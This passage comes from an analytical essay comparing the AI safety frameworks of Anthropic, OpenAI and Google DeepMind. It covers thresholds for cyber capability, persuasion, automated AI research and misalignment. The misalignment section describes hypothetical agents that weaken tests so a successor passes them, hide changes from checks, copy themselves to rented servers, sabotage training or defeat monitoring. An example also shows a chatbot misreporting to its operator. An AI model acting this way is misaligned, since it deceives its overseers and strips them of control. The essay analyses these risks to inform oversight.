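The next version might also be able to write exploits. Defenders want this ability too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. Even if the users and their purposes stayed the same, OpenAI would very likely classify the model as High. If it can also work unaided across many hardened systems, it is Critical. Anthropic would probably block exploit writing in Fable and offer it to vetted organisations through Mythos.

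The second version is the stronger test of the defensive argument, and a threshold handles it fairly well. OpenAI rates a model by what it can do, so the 95% does not lower the rating. The honest majority matters when the company chooses safeguards, and OpenAI suggests restricting access to trustworthy users as one of them. Defenders would still face delays and mistaken refusals, but they face them at Anthropic too, which knows that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless work. Anthropic already separates finding flaws in source code from riskier requests, but it does so in its filters, which it can adjust with each release, rather than in its policy.

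## Persuasion and harmful manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic has never had a threshold for either.

### What OpenAI used to track

In its 2023 beta framework, OpenAI defined persuasion risk as convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through anything from an article to a live conversation. It was mainly concerned that, while strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, a model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore set three of its four risk levels by comparison with human persuasion.

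| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effect |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Help for biased journalism, voter drives and ordinary scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to talk almost anyone into acting against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

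The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The High level is the weak point of the scale because OpenAI did not define a country-wide change agent, and it is hard to see whom researchers could recruit as a comparison group.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company removed persuasion when it re-sorted its categories to apply five new criteria for tracking a risk, but does not say which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion would now be "handled outside the Preparedness Framework", through the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. Unlike the old High level, none of these measures sets a level of ability at which OpenAI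 must hold back a release.

### What Google DeepMind added

The threshold Google DeepMind introduced in September 2025 covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI, so human persuaders are the natural comparison.

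Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the addition builds on Google DeepMind's research into the mechanisms that drive manipulation by generative AI. That explains how the company could write a threshold, but does little to explain why it considers the danger severe. The framework itself adds only the general reason it gives for all its domains.

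Google DeepMind still labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory", but the word has not always meant the same thing in its framework. In version 3.0 the company also applied it to its misalignment thresholds, which had no rules for when a risk is acceptable. The manipulation threshold had such rules from the start. In April 2026 Google DeepMind kept the manipulation threshold's wording and raised the recommended security from level 2 to 2+.

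The framework does not name the high-stakes contexts or specify how long a change of belief has to last, so an outsider would find those parts of the wording hard to apply.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The two companies use different words, so it matters whether those words differ in meaning. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) defines persuasion more broadly, to include deception, attention hijacking and relationship-building.

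Suppose a chatbot talks a retired teacher into moving her savings to a new fund. If it gives her accurate figures on fees and returns, it has persuaded her. If it follows the fund owner's instruction to invent a story that her bank is about to collapse, it has manipulated her. If it was told to give balanced advice, but pushed the fund and then reported to its operator that it had been balanced, it has deceived its operator. Safety researchers usually mean only this last case when they talk about deception by a model, and it belongs under misalignment.

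OpenAI's old category covered the first two cases and, through its deception tests, part of the third. Google DeepMind's category clearly covers only the second. Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, where a person directs the model, and defines the domain by "high manipulative capabilities" without defining manipulation.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about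 something non-political.

The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
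| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but forcing the AI to match a debater's message length and speed reduced its lead over the coached debaters to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This makes Simon's distinction hard to apply in practice, because reasons work much the same whether or not people can check them.

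In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

On OpenAI's old scale, these models are well past Medium because they clearly persuade better than randomly chosen people. They are not Critical, which would require convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest. After talking to the AI, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it, and changing one's opinion on a policy is not acting against one's interest. Whether the models are High depends on what counts as a country-wide change agent. OpenAI would have had to settle that question before releasing models like these if it had kept persuasion as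 a category.

The experiments are weaker evidence about severity at scale, because the researchers paid people to take part. Simon argues that winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Suppose a campaign texts a million opponents of a policy and 1% of them stay for a full conversation. On the study's figures, the AI would win over about 4,800 of those 10,000 people, and human persuaders between 2,400 and 3,400. That difference would not be catastrophic. The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

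### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

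Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

That is a good reason not to multiply laboratory effects by the number of people who use chatbots. The reason is weaker when people enter the conversation willingly, as romance scam victims do. The result also reflects how often the topic came up, not just how well the chatbot argued, so a topic that people discuss every day might produce a larger shift.

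Small effects can still matter if they reach enough people. If a chatbot had 50 million users and half of them opposed a policy, persuading one in a hundred of those opponents would change 250,000 minds, which could decide a close referendum. But only the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who had tampered with it, could do this. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is about outsiders misusing a model, so it does not address this kind of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that the builders of persuasive models could sway public contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

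### OpenAI's five criteria applied to persuasion

**Plausible.** Of OpenAI's criteria, persuasion meets this one most easily. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns are experimenting with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters. Tadepalli (2026) raises the main doubt in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asking why strong laboratory results have left no evidence of persuasion in the real world. That counts against the harm happening now, but OpenAI requires only a causal route by which it could happen.

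**Measurable.** Researchers can rank models by how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, although Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that has never tracked this risk. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and the gap between 1 point and 21 shows how much a test result can differ from everyday influence. Linch considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. On this criterion, OpenAI has a strong case for excluding persuasion.

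OpenAI's definition of **severe** harm counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election would count only if the winners went on to cause such harm. Neither experiment comes close to showing harm on that scale. The donation study is the closest either comes to evidence about fraud, but some pence from a £1 bonus is too small a sum to show much about whether a model could talk people out of their savings. However, one could make an indirect argument like the one OpenAI accepted for AI self-improvement, since a badly manipulated public could make many other dangers worse.

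Whether the risk is net new depends on who is doing the persuading. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and others that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. For 100,000 voters, that would save $2.5 million to $5.2 million out of $10 million, which gives a national party little new power. The change is larger for a small gang of scammers, who could never have hired enough skilled people to hold thousands of conversations at once.

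**Instantaneous or irremediable.** This is the criterion that persuasion most plausibly fails, because opinions change slowly and can change back. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could strengthen as well as weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, but that later corrections reversed the damage. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, which suggests that a company can reduce this risk without a threshold. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested.

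The effects of some kinds of persuasion are much harder to undo. Voters who learn a week after an election that a chatbot misled them cannot vote again, and a thief who tricks an employee into handing over a password may copy a model's weights within minutes. In 2023, OpenAI cited the second kind of harm, the extraction of secrets, as one reason for its Critical level.

Google DeepMind also considers this harm slow and thinks social defences can counter it, but it responds only by recommending a lower level of security.

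## Automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for a model's ability to automate AI research, though the ability does no direct harm. They set them mainly because faster AI research would bring forward every other danger in their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that automating AI research could by itself make all the other threats in its table "develop very quickly". Google DeepMind treats the ability as a risk factor for misuse, misalignment and wider effects on society. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that defences against today's models may not keep up with newer ones, which might also be harder to understand.

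Faster progress also leaves less time for testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to run a full assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms. If it grows ninefold a year, the six-month threshold is reached first. If progress is twice as fast, fourfold growth takes less than four months, and evaluators have over a third less time between assessments.

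OpenAI worries that its current oversight practices could then miss new risks, including losing control of the AI system. Anthropic says that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

### What each threshold requires

Anthropic calls this domain "automated R&D", OpenAI calls it "AI self-improvement" and Google DeepMind calls it "ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). Some thresholds are based on how much of the researchers' work a model can do, some are based on the pace of progress, and two can be met by either measure.

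| Threshold | Work a model can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times their cost | Double the pace expected without much help from AI, and double the fastest pace sustained without it |
| OpenAI, High | As much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Not used |
| OpenAI, Critical | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
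| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Not used | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" through use of the model |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | All the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Not used |

Anthropic's row covers AI and other fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. Both of its tests, however, are about AI research. A model that halved the time needed to design a new missile would fit the row's description without meeting either test. Anthropic says it evaluates only AI research for now because models are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess. When it first set a threshold in 2024, it also hoped that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields.

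### Replacing researchers

Anthropic's threshold covers its entire research staff, while Google DeepMind's covers "any team" working on AI capabilities, which could mean every team or just one. If it means every team, the two thresholds are close. If one team is enough, a model that automated a small group's routine work would cross Google DeepMind's threshold long before it crossed Anthropic's. Google DeepMind seems to mean every team, since it recommends security at level 4 on RAND's scale, which automating one small group would hardly justify.

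On cost, however, Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet. Anthropic counts a model as competitive at up to five times the cost of its staff, whereas Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable" costs, including all expenses. The wider margin seems better for a warning because the cost of running a given model tends to fall, so a system that is too expensive this year may be cheap the next. A company might also pay several times its salary bill for researchers who never stop working.

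OpenAI sets no cost limit, but it doesn't define "superhuman". It first describes Critical as "fully automated AI R&D", then defines that as either a superhuman agent or a fivefold acceleration. A system that did all of OpenAI's research exactly as well and as fast as people do would fit the description without meeting either criterion in the definition.

### Doubling the pace

Anthropic's pace test is easy to misread, because AI progress multiplies. Its example starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

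> 9 × 9 = 81

The yearly gain must therefore rise from 9-fold to 81-fold, not to 18-fold. In version 2.2, Anthropic used estimated yearly gains from 2018 to 2024: 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Their product is about 35, so the threshold was 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. If it had been 2-fold, the threshold would have been about 550.

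OpenAI's pace test requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, but only for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that the two companies' tests can require the same extra progress if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal pace. In Anthropic's example, a year at double pace gives an 81-fold gain instead of a 9-fold one, which is nine times the normal gain. Three months at normal pace give a gain of 9 to the power of 0.25, or 1.7, while three months at five times that pace give 9 to the power of 1.25, or 15.6, which is also nine times the normal gain.

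The tests can still produce different results. A company that kept up three times the normal pace for a year would make a 729-fold gain (9 × 9 × 9) instead of the normal 9-fold gain. That is 81 times as much progress as normal, but the company would never have met OpenAI's test.

OpenAI calls its pace test a "lagging indicator". A company that has progressed at five times the normal rate for three months has already made fifteen months' worth of progress, and the halt that OpenAI prescribes for Critical models would come after that. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting progress that it expects as well as progress that it observes. Google DeepMind's wording requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so it cannot apply in advance. It also gives no figure for "substantially", so the company could declare a crossing at one and a half times the historical rate or wait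 until it reached three times that rate.

### Two invented systems

Suppose one AI system replaces every researcher at a company at three times their cost. The company buys only as much research as before, so progress continues at the same pace. A second system replaces none of the researchers but triples the pace of progress, with every sign that the acceleration will continue.

| Threshold | Replaces everyone at three times the cost | Triples the pace |
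|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI, High | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Unclear | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Probably not crossed | Not crossed |

The first system makes a whole research staff redundant, yet it probably crosses neither of Google DeepMind's research thresholds, because the pace of research has not changed and three times the cost is hard to call comparable. OpenAI might have to halt all further development, depending on how it reads "superhuman". Anthropic would have to carry out its planned security projects and logging, but would not have to stop development unless one of its commitments about competitors applied.

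The second system is easier to classify. OpenAI would require only stronger security controls for it, while Google DeepMind would also require a safety case. Tripling the pace is therefore more serious under Google DeepMind's rules than replacing all its researchers, unless the replacement is cheap.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and required ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment risks. The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could double the pace of AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

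Splitting the threshold made sense because replacing a junior researcher is a much smaller step than doubling the pace of a whole field. It also gave Anthropic an earlier warning. Anthropic could rule out both thresholds simply by showing that a model could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, Anthropic had to argue directly about whether they had crossed either one. In February 2026, it conceded that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

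Two weeks after that admission, version 3.0 replaced both halves with a single row. By April, the threshold compared models with the whole research staff instead of an entry-level researcher. Of the three companies, only OpenAI now has a threshold in this domain for a model that merely helps researchers a great deal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, set the threshold at double the pace of progress that the company would expect without significant help from AI. Since version 3.4 in July, progress must also be double the fastest pace the company had seen over at least three model generations without such help. The April version required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but since July greater acceleration must seem likely.

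The second comparison matters when other sources of progress slow. Without AI systems doing research, a chip shortage might cut yearly progress from 9-fold to 3-fold. If those systems keep it at 9-fold, they have doubled the pace that Anthropic would otherwise expect, because two years of 3-fold progress would be needed to match one year of 9-fold progress (3 × 3 = 9). That could count as a crossing under the April wording. It would not count under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before the shortage.

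That ruling is reasonable while the two forces cancel out. If the shortage ended, though, progress could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold at a company that already depended on AI for much of its research. Anthropic could declare the threshold met in advance if it expected the shortage to end, since the rule allows for expected progress. The other companies' pace tests would not account for the offset either, because OpenAI compares progress with 2024 and Google DeepMind with historical rates. Only Anthropic has addressed the case explicitly.

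### Measuring the acceleration

A company can ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI, measure how much work AI does, or track how quickly its models improve. The measures that are easiest to collect differ most from the pace tests.

OpenAI's High threshold compares today's researchers with their own output in 2024, and asking them is an unreliable way to measure the difference. Few people remember accurately how much they finished two years ago, and recent hires have no 2024 output at the company to compare with. Staff also choose which tasks to give AI, and if they choose the ones it does well, their estimates will be a poor guide to the rest of the job.

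According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's figure that AI agents do three days' work for every day a human researcher works, and that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown.

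Three days' work is more than one assistant could provide, so the volume suggests that OpenAI's High threshold is at least close to being met. It is harder to tell whether the work matches that of a strong mid-career engineer, because following instructions on a well-defined task is only part of an engineer's job.

Such figures cannot show that progress is three or four times as fast. Suppose half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers, and AI makes the other half four times as fast. The project then takes 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of its former time, so it is only 1.6 times as fast. This is one reason Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress.

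Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses public benchmarks and internal data to argue that AI is already accelerating AI development, but says the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind reserves the right to judge what a model can do using information about its own progress, as well as tests of the model. It reasons that its own experience is a fair guide because no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. Its framework doesn't specify which measures of progress it would use.

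Capability indices are the closest measure of what the pace tests cover. An index merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare the speed of recent and earlier gains. Anterola and colleagues made this comparison using the index scores that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier 16-point rise, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had taken 357 days. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast (357 ÷ 134).

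The researchers concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold, but they were testing for a fivefold acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, and the same calculation suggests that Mythos did cross it, provided that the faster pace lasted and AI had plausibly caused it. The result is also imprecise because the researchers read the scores off a chart. An error of two points in the Mythos score would change the result to 2.3 or 3.0, depending on the direction of the error.

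Index scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, the software around the model and the computing power it may use to answer. An index measures past progress, since a model's gains come from the work of its predecessors, before the model itself could help. It also cannot separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips or staff. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing jumped at the same time. They also argue that the cause may not matter much, because faster progress brings the other risks sooner regardless. That is a good argument against Anthropic's condition that automation must plausibly be responsible, although the condition helps show whether the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

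The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave researchers extensive access to private data. AP (2026) summarised the result by saying that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

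In Anthropic's ninefold example, that range runs from a 17-fold yearly gain to a 729-fold one, with the 81-fold threshold in between. The baseline is also uncertain. If AI was already helping a good deal in 2025, progress in METR's comparison period was faster than it would have been without AI, and the true acceleration is larger than the estimate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the METR staff's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, which leave out much of what makes research hard.

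Outsiders can't check much of this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is fair and specific to this domain, because the details that would show whether AI is speeding up research are often the ones that would help a competitor speed up its own research.

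Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with Anthropic's policy and concluded, without seeing the redacted material, that the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic made the declaration Zinner describes, that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected future models. Both positions are defensible given METR's range, though Cotra's seems closer to the central estimate.

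The difference matters because the rule on outside review of redacted Risk Reports applies only to models that cross this threshold. The company can therefore meet the threshold through models it has yet to build without any of its existing models triggering the review.

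## Misalignment and loss of control

The companies worry about automated AI research partly because the AI systems doing it might not behave as their developers intend. They have found this risk harder to categorise than any weapons risk, and all three have changed where it appears in their frameworks since 2023. Anthropic now lists it separately, OpenAI requires safeguards against it mainly under cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind has merged it with AI research.

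### Six terms

Some of the six terms that people often use interchangeably for this danger name a tendency or an ability, and others name an act or an outcome. The examples in the table all concern a fictional AI agent that maintains a company's software.

| Term | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A tendency | The agent aims to make the software's tests pass, whether or not the software works |
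| Situational awareness | An ability | It can work out that it is running in a trial |
| Stealth | An ability | It can make a change that routine checks miss |
| Autonomous replication | An ability | It can rent a server and keep a copy of itself running there |
| Sabotage | An act | It weakens the tests so that its next version will pass them |
| Loss of control | An outcome | The firm can no longer correct the agent or switch it off |

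Misalignment, loss of control and autonomous replication can each occur without the others. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but nobody has lost control of it. A thief could order an obedient model to copy itself, and OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers copying on instruction as well as on the model's own initiative. A company could lose control of a well-behaved system if it came to depend on the system's work without being able to check it. A company that sets a threshold only for replication can therefore miss an agent that stays on the company's own servers but covertly sabotages the training of its successor.

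### Why lists built for misuse fit badly

For the weapons entries in their frameworks, companies estimate how much a model would help a person who wants to do harm. This measure, called uplift, and its baselines don't apply when the model itself does the harm, because there is no person to help.

The company also loses a convenient assumption. Among millions of users, a few will have bad intentions, so for misuse it is nearly enough to test what a model can do. Nobody knows a model's own tendencies in advance, and they matter as much as its abilities:

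> expected successful sabotage = number of runs × chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds unnoticed

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticises OpenAI's plans for showing that a model is aligned. It argues that observing a model's behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that the model won't take catastrophic actions too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a company runs an AI agent five million times a year, the agent attempts sabotage once in 100,000 runs, and 2% of its attempts get past the monitors. The company should expect 50 attempts a year and one success, but a test of 10,000 runs before release would have about a 90% chance of showing no attempts.

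If the company withdraws the agent the first time the monitors catch it, the expected number of successes falls from 1 to about 0.02, because the monitors will probably catch the first attempt.

A model's tendencies also depend on the setting it runs in. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. A company therefore has to measure a model's tendencies again when it changes the setting.

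### Anthropic: from escape to sabotage

Anthropic turned its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint in October 2024. Misalignment had no entry under its own name until February 2026, but Anthropic dealt with it under AI research, where the lower threshold required a written case on misalignment risks. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the dangers behind that threshold came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company and generally did not depend on theft of the model's weights.

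Since version 3.0, the row on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings has covered systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The first two conditions depend on how people use a system, so the same model could meet them at a company that lets it write training code but not at one that only uses it to draft press releases.

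Anthropic leaves a system's tendencies out of the threshold. Any system that could do the damage "if directed toward this goal" meets it, even without evidence that the system would. Anthropic considers evidence about tendencies later, when it argues that the risk is acceptable. This order seems right, because a company that waited for evidence of bad intentions before taking precautions would often get that evidence too late.

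For this category, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, developers could argue that their systems are incapable of it. As the systems improve, developers would need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people.

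Anthropic has a firmer rule for unreleased models. If it decides that a model in internal use poses much greater misalignment or research risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, though it can keep using the model in the meantime.

In 2023 Anthropic was guarding against a model that escapes, while the current row mainly covers one that stays inside the company and is trusted there. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first in AI companies and perhaps later in governments. In an AI company, a system could influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. A model that could copy itself across the internet, but that nobody relied on, would not clearly fit the current row.

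### OpenAI: from model autonomy to Research Categories

OpenAI's 2023 beta tracked model autonomy but, according to the commentary on version 2, had only one sentence about alignment. For the Critical level, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that a model would not begin Critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. The commentary's author found this frustrating because OpenAI did not explain how anyone could tell or how sure they would have to be.

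When OpenAI split its model autonomy category in April 2025, it kept tracking self-improvement and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories. It said that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and is tested differently, and that the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough for tracking. It also added sandbagging and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, defining both by a model's "ability and propensity". OpenAI thus went further than Anthropic in including tendencies in its definitions, but only for categories without thresholds.

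The potential responses OpenAI lists for these categories are uneven. If a model could undermine safeguards, OpenAI would require its case for any High or Critical model to hold up against that ability. If a model could replicate by itself, OpenAI would make replication a Tracked Category. It would then be writing the rules when it already needed them, as it had to do for Critical cyber capability in August.

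OpenAI also defines replication narrowly. The model's activities must amount to severe harm, and it must carry them out without the capabilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. A model that paid for its servers with the proceeds of fraud could qualify, but one that hacked into other people's servers would fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but hacking is one of the most likely ways for a model to spread without permission, so the definition leaves out much of what people fear.

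Outside the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has started to collect evidence of how its models behave. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The company's compliance document, unlike the Preparedness Framework, also has a separate heading for loss of control.

### Google DeepMind: four placements in two years

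In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its 2024 autonomy threshold and added deceptive alignment as a risk. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defined this as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, and set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out useful steps towards a goal. A model reached level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached level 2 if the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

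Google DeepMind planned to argue that a model below level 1 was safe because it was incapable of doing much damage. For a model at level 1, it would argue that automated monitoring could catch it misbehaving, and support this with "control evaluations" in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. A model was at level 2 by definition if neither argument worked, and the company did not yet have a way to show that such a model was safe. A model could therefore drop back below level 2 if the monitoring improved.

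The plan also assumed the worst about the model's tendencies, requiring the safety case to hold even if the model were trying to undermine human control. In the formula above, this sets the chance that the model tries to 100%, so the argument has to rest on ability and oversight alone.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind renamed the domain "misalignment" and kept both levels, but gave it less weight. It now described the section as illustrative only, gave it no rules for accepting risk, and left it out of the domains where it thought severe risks most likely. It had called monitoring an effective safeguard for level 1 in February, but now called it "one possible mitigation" and dropped the plan for safety cases.

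The April 2026 merger partly reversed this. Google DeepMind now treats machine learning research and misalignment as one tiered domain. The lower tier, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, repeats the old level 1 almost word for word. Above it are the two research CCLs, where the company expects dangers from misalignment, misuse and wider social effects to become severe. This arrangement fits a warning in the September framework that a model skilled at AI research might be better able to undermine human control, and that a developer might be tempted to give it more work because it is useful.

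Since the merger, Google DeepMind must add safeguards against misalignment, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if its periodic assessments show an unacceptable risk from high-risk internal use. Such use includes building Google's security systems and automating its research.

But nothing has replaced the old level 2. A model that could defeat monitoring but not speed up AI research would now reach only the TCL, which does not require a safety case. Such a model may be unlikely, since stealth and research both depend on general reasoning and long stretches of independent work. However, nobody has shown that the two abilities rise together, and such a model was what worried the company most in 2025.

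Google DeepMind may now also accept a model at the TCL if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies the harm would require. This is much easier to argue than that the model would be safe even if it were trying to cause harm, and it relies on evidence that can miss rare misbehaviour.

| Framework | What sets the response off | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, own row | Heavy reliance, wide access and some capacity for deception | Reports on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
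| OpenAI 2, cybersecurity | A High rating | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI 2, long-range autonomy | This ability, plus a High or Critical rating in any category | Possibly a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, TCL | Stealth and situational awareness | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if needed |

### Whether only OpenAI's cyber entry calls for safeguards

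*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's rules trigger safeguards against misalignment only in the cybersecurity category, though it qualifies this in footnotes. The framework's text largely supports the objection, since only the High level for cybersecurity names such safeguards in the table of Tracked Categories. The author suspects that even these might apply only to models that can also act alone for long periods. OpenAI mentions that combination when it describes the harm but does not make it a condition for the safeguards, so on a plain reading every model rated High in cybersecurity needs them.

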